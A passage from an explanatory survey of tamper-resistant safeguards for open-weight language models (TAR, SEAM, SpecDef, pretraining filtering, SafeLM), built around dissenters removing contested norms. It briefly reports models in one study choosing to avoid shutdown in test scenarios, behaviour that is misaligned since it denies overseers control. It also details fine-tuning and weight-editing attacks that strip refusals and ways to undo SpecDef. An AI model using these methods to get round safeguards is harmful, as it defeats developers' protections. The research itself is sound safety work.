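The researchers trained a separate version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of three subjects. They attacked each version in 24 to 26 ways, mostly with full fine-tuning for 500 steps, and repeated every attack three times. They measured the knowledge each version retained after the attacks with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on which random guessing scores 25%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the attacks.

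| Subject | No safeguard | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | LLMU after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 |

The attacks recovered little of the blocked knowledge from the TAR models and most of it from LLMU. The biosecurity result is the most informative because the unprotected model had far more knowledge of that subject than of the other two. It is also the only subject for which the researchers had a good dataset that TAR training had not used. The attacks on the other two versions used the same text collections as the defence.

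WMDP tests expert knowledge rather than asking about weapons directly. Its designers treat this knowledge as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, reasoning that a model without the expert knowledge would also lack the hazardous knowledge. A low score therefore also means that the model has lost expert knowledge with ordinary uses.

General ability also fell, with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, dropping by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three versions. That figure leaves out the subjects closest to each blocked one, including the losses in biology that a biologist would notice most. A developer can reduce the damage by giving the tamper-resistance loss less weight. Cutting its weight from 4 to 1 raised general accuracy in the biosecurity version from 54.7% to 62.5%, but also raised accuracy on the blocked questions after attack from 35.2%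 to 39.9%.

Tamirisa and colleagues also removed each main component of the biosecurity version in turn. With only the initial safeguard, the attacks raised accuracy on the blocked questions from 27.3% to 61.6%, so nearly all of the durability came from the simulated attacks used in training. Without the initial safeguard, the attacks lowered accuracy from 47.3% to 35.5%, even though they were meant to teach the model the blocked subject.

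Users could still teach the models other material. Fine-tuning on economics raised the biosecurity version's score on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on the blocked questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. As in the trainability tests of representation noising, the new material was unrelated to what the developer wanted to block.

### A preference loss for refusals

Maximum entropy is a poor goal for a refusal safeguard. A model that finds every next token equally likely writes gibberish, but a model that refuses has to understand the request and answer in coherent sentences. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore replaced entropy with the loss from direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of safety training that compares two answers to the same prompt. For a prompt x, a refusal r and a harmful answer h, the loss is:

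L = −log σ(β · [log(π(r|x) / π₀(r|x)) − log(π(h|x) / π₀(h|x))])

Here π is the probability the attacked model assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability the original model assigns to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a scale factor. The loss is low when the refusal is more likely, relative to the harmful answer, under the attacked model than under the original.

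The simulated attackers trained on a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic that contains pairs of answers and marks which answer in each pair people preferred. They used only the rejected answers, which the defence paired with refusals. To protect a rule against explicit fiction in this way, a developer would need love scenes paired with refusals.

The researchers tested the safeguard with five fine-tuning attacks that used a separate dataset of 541 harmful conversations. They measured the attack success rate on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that includes jailbreaks. Before tampering, they measured general ability on MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations out of 10.

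| Method | Attack success before tampering (%) | Attack success after tampering (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 14.7 | 72.5 | 8.1 |
| Representation noising | 18.8 | 74.5 | 6.2 |
| TAR | 31.4 | 63.9 | 6.3 |

TAR had the lowest attack success after tampering, but it was only 8.6 points lower than ordinary refusal training, and the model still fulfilled nearly two thirds of the requests it was supposed to refuse. Before any tampering, it fulfilled twice as many of these requests as the model with ordinary refusal training, so users who never changed the weights got a less safe model that was also worse at conversation. The comparison with representation noising is rough because that model was built on the older Llama-2-7B.

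The paper's text and table disagree on some of these numbers. In the text, TAR's attack success after tampering is 61.7% and its drop in MT-Bench is 1.7 points, while the table gives 63.9% and 1.8 points. The text also reports that attack success rose above 77% for the other methods, but in the table this is not true of ordinary refusal training. None of these discrepancies changes the ranking.

During training, the attacked copies came to prefer refusals in almost every pair. The much weaker test results suggest that this success did not carry over well to new data and longer attacks. A model can also rank a refusal above one particular harmful answer and still write a different harmful answer when asked. The refusal version is the relevant one for a contested norm, since a developer who objects to explicit fiction wants the model to decline to write it, not to lose its knowledge of sex.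 Going by these results, most attempts to remove such a norm would succeed.

### Weaknesses the researchers report

TAR protects best against attacks like the ones it trained on. The knowledge safeguards worked less reliably against some learning rates outside the training range and against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. One kind of attack broke an earlier biosecurity version, raising accuracy on the blocked questions to 58.7%, but reached only 29.7% after the researchers added a short form of it to the simulated attacks. They take this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them. But developers can't patch a copy that has already been released, and users can keep looking for new attacks on it for years.

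When TAR did block an attack, the attacked model also lost much of its general ability. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable, since keeping the model useful is the attacker's problem. They concede that it could also hurt ordinary users, who might end up with a poor model if their training data happened to include blocked material. With a harm dataset of general biology, this could easily happen to someone fine-tuning a model on medical notes. If the blocked subject were sex, a publisher training a model on its back catalogue would face the same risk.

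They also expect computing cost to be an obstacle for larger models. They corrected errors in their data handling after outside researchers found flaws in the original tests, and then reported consistent protection for 500 steps but variable protection at 1,000.

More generally, they write that tamper resistance raises the initial cost of misuse but that people can eventually get around it.

### Cheaper simulated attackers

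Later methods have tried to reduce the computation needed to simulate attacks. *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2025) replaces the simulated fine-tuning with a hypernetwork, a smaller neural network that outputs weights for another model. The hypernetwork takes the main model's activations on a harmful prompt as input and produces a change to the weights that should make the harmful answer more likely. For each layer it targets, the change is the product of two thin matrices, so specifying it takes far fewer numbers than the layer contains.

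Training alternates between the two networks. The hypernetwork first learns to produce a change that makes the model prefer harmful answers to safe ones. The developer then freezes the hypernetwork and trains the model to prefer the safe answers even with the harmful change in place. Because the hypernetwork computes the change in one pass, the developer can differentiate through the hypernetwork exactly, without a straight-through approximation. A separate loss, computed with the harmful change removed, preserves general ability while reducing interference between the two goals.

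Sanyal and colleagues tested AntiDote on ten models with between 0.6 billion and 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on a mixture of 20% harmful and 80% harmless data, then measured the percentage of unsafe answers. The largest model, Gemma-3-27B, gave unsafe answers 9.8% of the time with AntiDote, 33.0% with TAR, 43.5% with representation noising and 44.2% with ordinary fine-tuning. Booster, a rival method, came much closer to AntiDote at 13.5%, and did slightly better than it on one of the ten models. Booster and TAR also did marginally better against some jailbreaks that surround a harmful request with harmless material.

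These results cover only part of the paper's threat model, which places no limit on the attacker's method or budget. The hypernetwork produces only one restricted type of weight change, and the main test used only one mixture of data. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* classes AntiDote as a defence designed mainly for parameter-efficient fine-tuning and argues that full fine-tuning remains a neglected threat.

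The same paper proposes an alternative called PATCHER, which keeps the simulated fine-tuning but runs it less often. The developer carries out one long attack, records the total change in the weights as a vector δ, and reuses it for many defensive updates. Each update lowers the model's error on safe answers both at its current weights θ and at θ + δ. According to the paper's theory, reusing δ for a limited time adds little to the error in the gradient, so the developer can simulate longer attacks than with TAR, which needs a new one for every update.

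The main tests used full fine-tuning on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After an attack with data from BeaverTails, the collection used to test representation noising, the attack success rate on a standard set of harmful requests was 18.2% for PATCHER, 56.0% for ordinary safety training and 91.2% for TAR. But PATCHER's advantage depended heavily on the attacker's data. After fine-tuning on a different harmful dataset, its attack success rate on the same requests was 71.4%, compared with 76.1% for ordinary safety training.

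## Training that makes retraining costly or destructive

Representation noising and TAR are designed to stop a model from learning blocked material. SEAM instead makes the model lose its general ability when somebody fine-tunes it towards blocked behaviour. SpecDef rescales the weights so that fine-tuning on any material, blocked or not, becomes extremely slow or breaks the model.

### How SEAM couples two kinds of training

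Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, argue that earlier defences fail because harmful examples still produce a useful gradient, which training uses to adjust the weights and lower the loss. Somebody who trains harder or on more examples therefore eventually succeeds. Their method, SEAM, alters the model so that training on harmful examples damages its general abilities. It builds on the self-destructing models of Henderson and colleagues, which were meant to fail only at the blocked task.

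Let g_a be the gradient on harmful examples and g_b the gradient on harmless ones. The self-destructive loss is their cosine similarity:

L_sd = (g_a · g_b) / (‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖)

The cosine similarity between the gradients is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The developer trains the model to make it as low as possible.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradient of the harmful loss is (1, 0) while the gradient of the benign loss is (−0.8, 0.6). Both gradients have length 1, so their cosine similarity is −0.8. An attacker who lowers the harmful loss with a step size of 0.1 changes the weights by (−0.1, 0). For small steps, each loss changes by roughly the dot product of its gradient and the step. The harmful loss falls by about 0.1, and the benign loss rises by about (−0.8)(−0.1) = 0.08. If the benign gradient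 were (0.8, 0.6), the same step would lower the benign loss by about 0.08. Both gradients change as the weights move, so only experiments can show whether they stay opposed over hundreds of steps.

The full loss has three terms:

L = L_ul + α · L_up + β · L_sd

The unlearning term, L_ul, increases the model's error on harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps to bring the error down and does more damage to the model in the process. The term L_up rewards refusals to the same harmful questions and keeps the unlearning from ruining the model. Without L_up, the model scored close to chance on general tests. Without L_sd, its general ability largely survived the attacks, which suggests that the opposed gradients cause the collapse.

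Minimizing L_sd exactly would require second derivatives for every pair of weights, which is impractical for a model with billions of weights. Wang and colleagues instead compute each gradient at the current weights and again at slightly shifted ones, then divide the difference by the size of the shift, ε. They prove that the error of this estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to ε. Rounding errors dominate if ε is too small, however, and Wang and colleagues settled on 0.001.

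### What the collapse looks like

The main tests used Llama-2-7B, with 4,000 BeaverTails examples as the harm dataset and 4,000 general instructions as the benign data. The researchers then attacked the model by fine-tuning it on 1,000 other BeaverTails examples for 250 steps, repeating each test 20 times. The table shows average harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100 and ability as the average score on four general tests.

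| Learning rate | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, undefended | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 2.6 | 51.7 | 47.9 |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 3.1 | 50.6 | 42.7 |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 5.5 | 49.7 | 39.3 |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 0.2 | 49.8 | 25.8 |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 26.6 |

Before the attacks, the undefended model scored 51.6 for ability and the SEAM model scored 50.8, so the defence reduced ability only slightly. After training at a learning rate of 0.00005, the SEAM model still refused in full sentences. At 0.0001, it answered a question about poisons with a long string of words such as "to", "you" and "the", mixed with punctuation.

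Wang and colleagues then tried to repair a collapsed model with 50 passes through 10,000 examples. Its ability score rose from 24.5 to at most 25.8. Collapse deters retraining less than this result suggests, because anyone with an open-weight model can delete the ruined copy and use the original again. The user still loses the time and money spent on training and doesn't get the model they wanted.

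By the paper's definition, an attack succeeds if harmfulness exceeds 10 while ability stays above 30. No attack in the main series on Llama-2-7B succeeded, but some attacks on other models did. After one attack, a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 17.5 for harmfulness and 40.4 for ability. After another, an 8-billion-parameter version scored 12.6 and 35.5. The undefended versions scored over 77 for harmfulness in the same tests, so SEAM still gave substantial protection. SEAM also lowered the larger model's ability by about 6 points before any attack.

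SEAM offers little protection against tampering that doesn't use fine-tuning. Editing the weights directly to weaken refusals produced an attack success rate of 98%, compared with 99% for the undefended model. Additional training on more varied refusals reduced the rate to 36%.

Other groups have built self-destructing language models in different ways. According to Wang and colleagues, CTRAP trains a model to repeat a fixed token after a simulated step of harmful fine-tuning, and SDD lowers the probability of good answers during such fine-tuning. Token Buncher applies self-destruction to harmful reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores instead of example answers.

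### Whose data would trigger it

SEAM's effect depends on the direction of the user's gradient, not on the user's purpose. In the two-weight example, suppose a novelist's love scenes produce a gradient of (0.8, 0.6), whose cosine similarity with the harmful gradient is 0.8. A step of 0.1 raises the benign loss by 0.028, about a third as much as the abuser's step. A gradient of (0.8, −0.6) is equally similar to the harmful one, but the same size of step raises the benign loss by 0.1, more than the abuser's step does. If the developer had put love scenes in the harm dataset, the novelist's gradient could be almost the same as the harmful one, and SEAM would penalize a legitimate dissenter as it does an abuser.

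Wang and colleagues did not test what happens when a user tries to teach the model a contested norm. In their closest experiment, the harm dataset covered seven of the 14 BeaverTails categories and the attack used the other seven. At the highest learning rate, ability fell to 26.6, so training on subjects the developer never listed can also trigger the collapse. BeaverTails includes sexually explicit material, but the paper does not give results by category.

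Another experiment used 2,000 requests that sound sensitive but are harmless, with answers written by GPT-5-mini. Fine-tuning on them left the SEAM model's ability intact and cut its mistaken refusals of safe requests from 16% to 8%. This suggests that a nurse could fine-tune the model on data that mention overdoses without damaging its ability. The result is weaker evidence about contested norms, since the answers presumably stayed within what SEAM's developers would accept. The researchers also used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which had caused only modest damage in earlier tests even with harmful data.

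They also fine-tuned the model on multiple-choice questions about law and politics, including moral disputes and US foreign policy. SEAM scored 53.5% and the undefended model 52.8%. A user can apparently train a SEAM model to answer exam questions on contested subjects, but this result doesn't show whether a user can train it to take a different position on them.

In another test, only 20% of the data was harmful, and the rest was ordinary instructions. SEAM's harmfulness score reached 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the undefended model, while SEAM's ability score stayed at 50.8. If a developer had blocked love scenes this way, a publisher that trained the model on a back catalogue containing some might get a working model that had learned everything except how to write them. The publisher might not realize that a safeguard was responsible.

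### How a matrix's spectrum limits training speed

SpecDef needs no harm dataset because it interferes with all training. It exploits the spectrum of a weight matrix, which is the set of the matrix's singular values. A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another, and its singular values measure how much it stretches the input in different directions.

A model that multiplies its input by a and then by b returns the input unchanged if a = b = 1, or if a = 1,000 and b = 0.001. In the second case, a small change in b has a thousand times the effect on the output. If the loss is half the squared error and the input is 1, the largest curvature (how quickly the slope of the loss changes) rises from 2 in the first case to about 1,000,000 in the second.

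Basic gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature. In this example, the limit falls from 1 to about 0.000002. Any other weights in the model are trained at the same learning rate, so they learn slowly too. At a rate of 0.000001, a weight with a curvature of 1 moves a millionth of the remaining distance to its optimum per step, or about 0.1% in 1,000 steps.

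In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues turn this into a general method. They start from a known result for smooth, bowl-shaped losses. The best method that uses only slopes can guarantee a loss within ε of the minimum after about this many steps:

k = √(2Ld² / ε) − 1

Here L bounds the curvature, and d is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. Making L 10,000 times larger multiplies the number of steps by about 100. Language models' losses are not bowl-shaped, but a similar guarantee for other smooth losses also worsens as L grows.

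A defender could instead try to increase d, the distance from the model's starting weights to good weights for the attacker's task, or trap the attacker's training at a poor solution. Rosati and colleagues consider both unpromising, because a pretrained model already starts close to good weights for most tasks, and poor solutions that training cannot escape are rare and hard to find.

Their main theorem links curvature to a single weight matrix B:

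σ₁(H) ≥ σ(A) · σ₁(B) · σ(C) · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and σ₁ denotes a matrix's largest singular value. A and C represent the parts of the network around B, and σ(A) and σ(C) are one singular value of each. The cosines measure how well the main directions of these matrices line up. Increasing σ₁(B) forces the curvature up unless one of the other factors is close to zero. The researchers checked the bound directly on very small networks but rely on training experiments for full-sized language models.

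### A lock on all retraining

SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few layers by a factor α and inserts extra layers that cancel the change, so the outputs stay the same apart from rounding errors. In tests, scores on standard benchmarks moved by at most one point, even with α at one billion. Processing ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took under 15 seconds and a tiny fraction of the computation that TAR needs.

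Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to a Llama model from which another method had removed biosecurity knowledge. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning raised accuracy on the blocked questions above 60% within about 120 steps. When α was 10,000, every run at all five learning rates broke the model, which the researchers define as doubling its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. This took fewer than 20 steps on average. In practice, SpecDef's effect resembles SEAM's, since learning rates high enough to teach the model anything destroy it.

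The right factor α depends on the task. Stopping harmful fine-tuning in every run took an α of one million. Smaller factors can speed up harmful fine-tuning, because some common training algorithms initially learn faster when gradients are larger.

Two tests on the image generator Stable Diffusion involved contested norms. Rosati and colleagues started with versions already trained, by another method, not to produce nudity or imitate Van Gogh. After retraining on nude images, the model produced nudity in about 119 of 205 test images without SpecDef and in none with it. SpecDef also kept the model from relearning Van Gogh's style over 50 passes through the training data. The researchers treat such retraining as an attack, but an artist who retrained the model for a life-drawing course would face the same obstacle.

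SpecDef blocks all training, including harmless training such as a hospital fine-tuning a model on medical notes. Rosati and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that future versions could target particular kinds of data. Until then, a developer cannot use SpecDef to protect one contested norm without also blocking harmless fine-tuning.

*Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, an associated workshop paper by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, presents the global block as a feature. It compares the block to digital rights management, the technical locks companies put on films and software, and to the laws against circumventing them. Such laws can forbid breaking a lock even for an otherwise lawful purpose, so a similar law for AI models could deter a novelist who had the skill to remove the lock.

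### What a determined adversary can do

Rosati and colleagues also prove a limit on their approach. If the largest singular value is M, an adversary who understands the defence can reduce it to M^(1/k) by making the model about k times larger. Doubling the model's size would reduce a value of 1,000,000 to 1,000, and tripling the size would reduce the value to 100. The defender gains little by choosing a larger M, because squaring M only doubles the k the adversary needs.

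They argue that this applies to any safeguard that works by slowing harmful training. Under standard assumptions about the rest of the network, only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit while leaving the model's outputs unchanged, so a defender has no better part of the network to modify. It is less clear whether the result covers SEAM, which relies on opposed gradients instead of slow training.

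The researchers tested the limit on a 360-million-parameter language model with SpecDef on all layers. Undoing the defence required making the model roughly four to ten times larger, depending on α. In the most demanding case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. A good home computer could handle that, but a similar increase for an 8-billion-parameter model would put retraining beyond most individuals. Rosati and colleagues also concede that SpecDef is not secure against someone who recognizes how it works.

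They therefore recommend such methods for preventing accidental damage to safeguards and deterring people with little skill or money, but say the methods would not stop a state weapons programme. The people deterred would include most users who object to a contested norm, unless someone more skilled shared an unlocked copy.

Even if a model could not be retrained, people could still use distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. *Undistillable Open Language Models with Teacher Scrambling* proposes preventing this by scrambling a model's ranking of possible next tokens while preserving its performance on tasks. Models distilled from a scrambled model did worse than models trained with label smoothing, a standard technique that doesn't require an existing model. Combined with effective protection against retraining, scrambling would make it harder for dissenters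 to transfer a model's abilities to one they could retrain.

A developer might also want to let some people change the model. *Secret Coordinates* (Choi) explores weights that are easier to edit with a secret key than without it. The proof covers only a restricted type of edit in a two-layer linear model, which is far simpler than a language model. If the idea worked at full scale, whoever controlled the key could decide which users were allowed to change the model's norms.

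## Safeguards built in during pretraining

TAR, SEAM and SpecDef start from a finished model that already has the capability the developer wants to block. Later training mostly hides that capability, according to Jain and colleagues' "wrapper" account, so some researchers moved the safeguard into pretraining. If a model never learned a subject, a short retraining can't uncover it, and anyone who wants the capability has to teach it from the beginning.

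### Filtering out a subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter first searches every training document for key terms, such as "pathogen", which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. It keeps documents with fewer than two of these terms, which were more than 90% of the total. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then scores the rest to separate dangerous topics from harmless biology. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model itself.

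The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the unfiltered data. For another, they skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more key terms, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final phase with higher-quality text. For a third, they used the classifier in the final phase and removed only 5.0% of that phase's documents.

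The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add to a finished model to suppress harmful knowledge. Circuit breaking trains the model so that its activations on harmful text are at right angles to the original ones, while those on harmless text stay the same. A second version adds simulated attacks on the activations during training. The researchers left out TAR, which they considered compute-intensive and delicate.

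The researchers also had to correct a flaw in the biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice test also used for TAR. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, well above chance. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

Before tampering, the filtered models scored no better than chance in this second format. They did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions, though circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more. Filtering did not appear to reduce overall performance outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

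### How much retraining the filter withstood

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the blocked subject, which O'Brien and colleagues say is over ten times what earlier safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on the blocked subject unchanged. Filtering was less effective when the researchers altered the models' activations directly, which raised multiple-choice scores surprisingly well but failed in the other test format.

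Ten thousand steps is not much computation in absolute terms, since the longest attacks took only about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. The researchers think the real obstacle may be obtaining good training data. WMDP's text collections and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and data with truly dangerous information would probably be harder to produce.

People who object to a contested norm can usually obtain the material that a filter removes. A novelist can find many published love scenes, and a community that rejects one account of a border dispute has its own newspapers and histories. A filter against such material might therefore be much easier to undo than the biology results suggest.

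The experiments also covered only one subject and one size of model. The models had no instruction training and were weaker than other open-weight models of similar size. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other forms of tampering could probably recover more than theirs did.

### Supplying what the model never learned

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. To measure this ability, O'Brien and colleagues built a test of 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. When the researchers put the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. A user could supply the missing facts in the same way by connecting such a model to a search engine, although the researchers note that this user could also read the search results directly.

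Circuit breaking addressed this weakness by stopping the models from using the abstracts. Adding it to a filtered model also improved resistance to prompts with worked examples and to changes in the activations, while results on the other tests were comparable. But none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood fine-tuning when the prompt also included an abstract.

Someone who disagrees with a filter can most easily work around it by putting the missing text in the prompt. If a model has never seen a minority's account of a historical event, a member of that minority can paste the account in and ask for a summary, without retraining the model. Circuit breaking would remove this option for users who cannot fine-tune a model.

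O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the models false biology, rather than only keep them ignorant of the real subject, by adding false texts to the final phase of pretraining. This made the models slightly slower to learn real biology during later fine-tuning, but often raised their scores on the blocked questions. The researchers suspect that the false texts familiarised the models with biology without giving them a coherent set of wrong beliefs. Others had succeeded with a similar technique, so developers may still be able to teach a model falsehoods this way.

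### Writing conduct into the data

Filtering controls which facts a model learns. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to teach rules of conduct during pretraining as well. They trained SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on a corpus in which they had rewritten or labelled unsafe material instead of deleting it.

Two classifiers first scored each text from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), and the researchers kept the higher score. What happened next depended on that score:

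- For texts that scored 1 to 3, a language model produced new versions that explained why the material was sensitive. It wrote them as classroom scripts, podcasts or family conversations. A web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism.
- Texts that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses and gives a reason. The researchers then had these dialogues rewritten as educational articles, which they call moral education.
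- In a further version, the researchers inserted a special warning marker throughout unsafe texts, so that the model learned to expect it near such material. When the model writes, a search procedure considers several continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker.

The scoring instructions contain contested norms. They rate brief mentions of political or religious beliefs as "slightly unsafe" and non-graphic sexual content as "moderately unsafe". Both scores fall in the range for rewriting, and the rewriting instructions call for text suitable for middle-school students. The refusal dialogues also cover adult content. A novelist using SafeLM would therefore face a restriction introduced during pretraining.

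Maini and colleagues gave every version the same kind of ordinary safety training, after which all of them refused nearly every harmful request. They then fine-tuned the models on math word problems, which are unrelated to safety, and measured the attack success rate again.

| Pretraining data | Attack success after harmless fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|
| Unaltered web text | 38.8 |
| Only texts scored 0 | 43.8 |
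| Safe texts and rewritten texts | 33.6 |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1 |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0 |
| The same, with warning markers | about 8 |

When the researchers introduced the markers only after pretraining, the rate was about 30%, so the timing made a large difference. The version with moral education averaged 42.9% on general ability tests, compared with 42.8% for the version trained on unaltered web text.

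The lowest attack success rate appears to depend on the search procedure, which operates outside the weights. Anyone running an open-weight model can skip that procedure, so the 20.0% rate is probably the better guide for such models. The test also measured only accidental damage, because word problems don't teach a model to behave differently. The results therefore cannot show how SafeLM would respond to a user who set out to change its norms.

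### Knowledge and propensities

Maini and colleagues found that training only on safe text made their model less safe, which seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. They suggest that a model must see harmful material to learn how to respond to it, and conclude that safety "is not about censorship". O'Brien and colleagues ran fine-tuning attacks on variants of a filtered model from the SafeLM project and found that these variants were not consistently more resistant than unfiltered ones.

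O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering training data builds durable safeguards against knowledge but not against propensities, which would reconcile the results. Knowledge, such as a laboratory technique, is precise, and a model can learn it only from a small part of the training data, which a filter can remove. A propensity is a tendency to act in a certain way, such as producing toxic text, attempting to comply with harmful requests or following a set of principles. It doesn't require precise knowledge, so a model can pick it up from almost any text or from a little later training.

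Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction in their review of later work, although the two papers share several authors. They conclude that filtering out entire fields of science or engineering can produce more durable safeguards, while filtering for toxicity, refusals or niche scientific topics does not. The evidence is mixed even for technical knowledge, and they cite a study that found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They also leave open whether filtering can separate closely related abilities, such as attacking and defending computer systems.

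On this account, filtering is poorly suited to enforcing many contested norms. A refusal to write explicit fiction is a propensity, and a model trained on ordinary novels has most of what it needs to write a love scene. Removing that ability would require discarding a great deal of fiction from the training data. Filtering would work better against a contested subject that consists of specific facts, such as a massacre that a government denies.

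### Whether models drift back

Filtering and rewriting are based on the assumption that what a model learns in pretraining is harder to change than what it learns later. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of why this might be so. The theory starts from the equivalence between prediction and compression, since a model that predicts a text well can also be used to store it in fewer bits. A model of limited size must divide its capacity among its training data, and it compresses best overall by favouring the largest dataset.

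Let D₁ be the pretraining data and D₂ the much smaller safety data, with |D₁| and |D₂| their sizes. After a little further training on a third dataset, let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the amounts by which the model's fit to each of the first two gets worse. Ji and colleagues derive that, up to a constant factor:

Δ₂ / Δ₁ ≈ |D₁| / |D₂|

If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the safety data, the fit to the safety data deteriorates roughly 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker one further. They call the tendency to return to pretraining behaviour "elasticity".

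They tested it in two ways. In the first, they fine-tuned a model in three stages and saved a copy after each. They then trained later copies on answers from earlier ones (backward) and earlier copies on answers from later ones (forward). Training backward gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. With safety data and Llama-2-7B, for example, the loss was 0.273 going back from the second copy to the first and 0.281 going forward. Some gaps were tiny, the smallest being 0.0002. An earlier copy's answers might also be easier to predict, which would lower the loss even if the model had no tendency to revert.

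For the second test, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started with better safety scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The decline then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues take as a sign that the models were back near their pretraining behaviour. It could also mean that the scores had little further to fall. The effect was stronger in larger models, across three sizes from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. It was also stronger with more pretraining, across versions of one small model trained on 2 trillion to 3 trillion tokens.

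Ji and colleagues say that the theory rests on an assumption about how the data are distributed, and that cost kept them from testing it across the whole of pretraining and safety training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) accepts the theory but argues that some training examples trigger the reversion more strongly than others, and that the strongest triggers are those furthest from what the safety-trained model would predict. A novelist's love scenes would be such examples for a model that refuses explicit fiction.

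### Norms learned early and norms added late

The theorem treats all the datasets as if the model compressed them together, so it concerns how much data supports a behaviour and gives no special weight to what came first. Newer experiments also suggest that early training is not always more durable. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), Sam, Goyal and colleagues, including several of SafeLM's developers, trained models on safe text and introduced the SafeLM material at the start, after 20% or 60% of pretraining, or never. With ordinary text generation, starting after about 20% gave the best safety following harmless fine-tuning. With the search procedure that avoids warning markers, starting immediately was best. Models that started later also saw less of the material, but seeing more did not consistently make a model safer, so Sam and colleagues conclude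 that timing itself matters.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found that even very late additions to pretraining data can have a lasting effect. They pretrained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on data that included about 1% invented documents about AI systems behaving well. In two-choice scenarios, such as whether to accept being shut down or try to avoid it, this model made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the documents. After both models received the same safety training and a prompt with general instructions to behave well, the difference persisted, with rates of 9% and 34%.

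Timing mattered less than the theory might suggest. After safety training, a model trained on the documents throughout pretraining chose badly 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model trained on a tenth as many, all in the last 1% of training. Simple reversion also doesn't easily explain why a model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AI systems made fewer bad choices after safety training than one trained only on ordinary text.

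If elasticity is real, how hard a norm is for dissenters to change depends on where it came from. A company's rule against explicit fiction is easy to undo because it rests on a small amount of late training, while the underlying web text contains plenty of such fiction. An outlook that runs through most of the corpus, such as the assumption that a family means a married man and woman with children, would be much harder to change because a minority's texts would have to outweigh a far larger body of writing. Concern about this difficulty dates from 2021, when it was called "value lock".

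A developer could use the same effect on purpose by rewriting the corpus to express a contested norm throughout. This would take much more work than ordinary safety training, since SafeLM required more than 100 billion tokens of rewritten text. But dissenters can also add text late in training. Tice and colleagues' final stage used only a billion tokens, half of them from invented documents. If computing time is proportional to the number of tokens, their figure of about 20,000 processor-hours for a full training run implies roughly 36 for that stage. A small publisher could afford that, but would still need the expertise and several hundred million tokens of suitable text.

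## Independent tests of the robustness claims

The designers of these safeguards ran most of the tests described so far. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues from Princeton University and Google re-tested the published models for representation noising and TAR. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. One member of the team, Peter Henderson, had led the earlier work on self-destructing models, so the criticism did not come from opponents of the idea.

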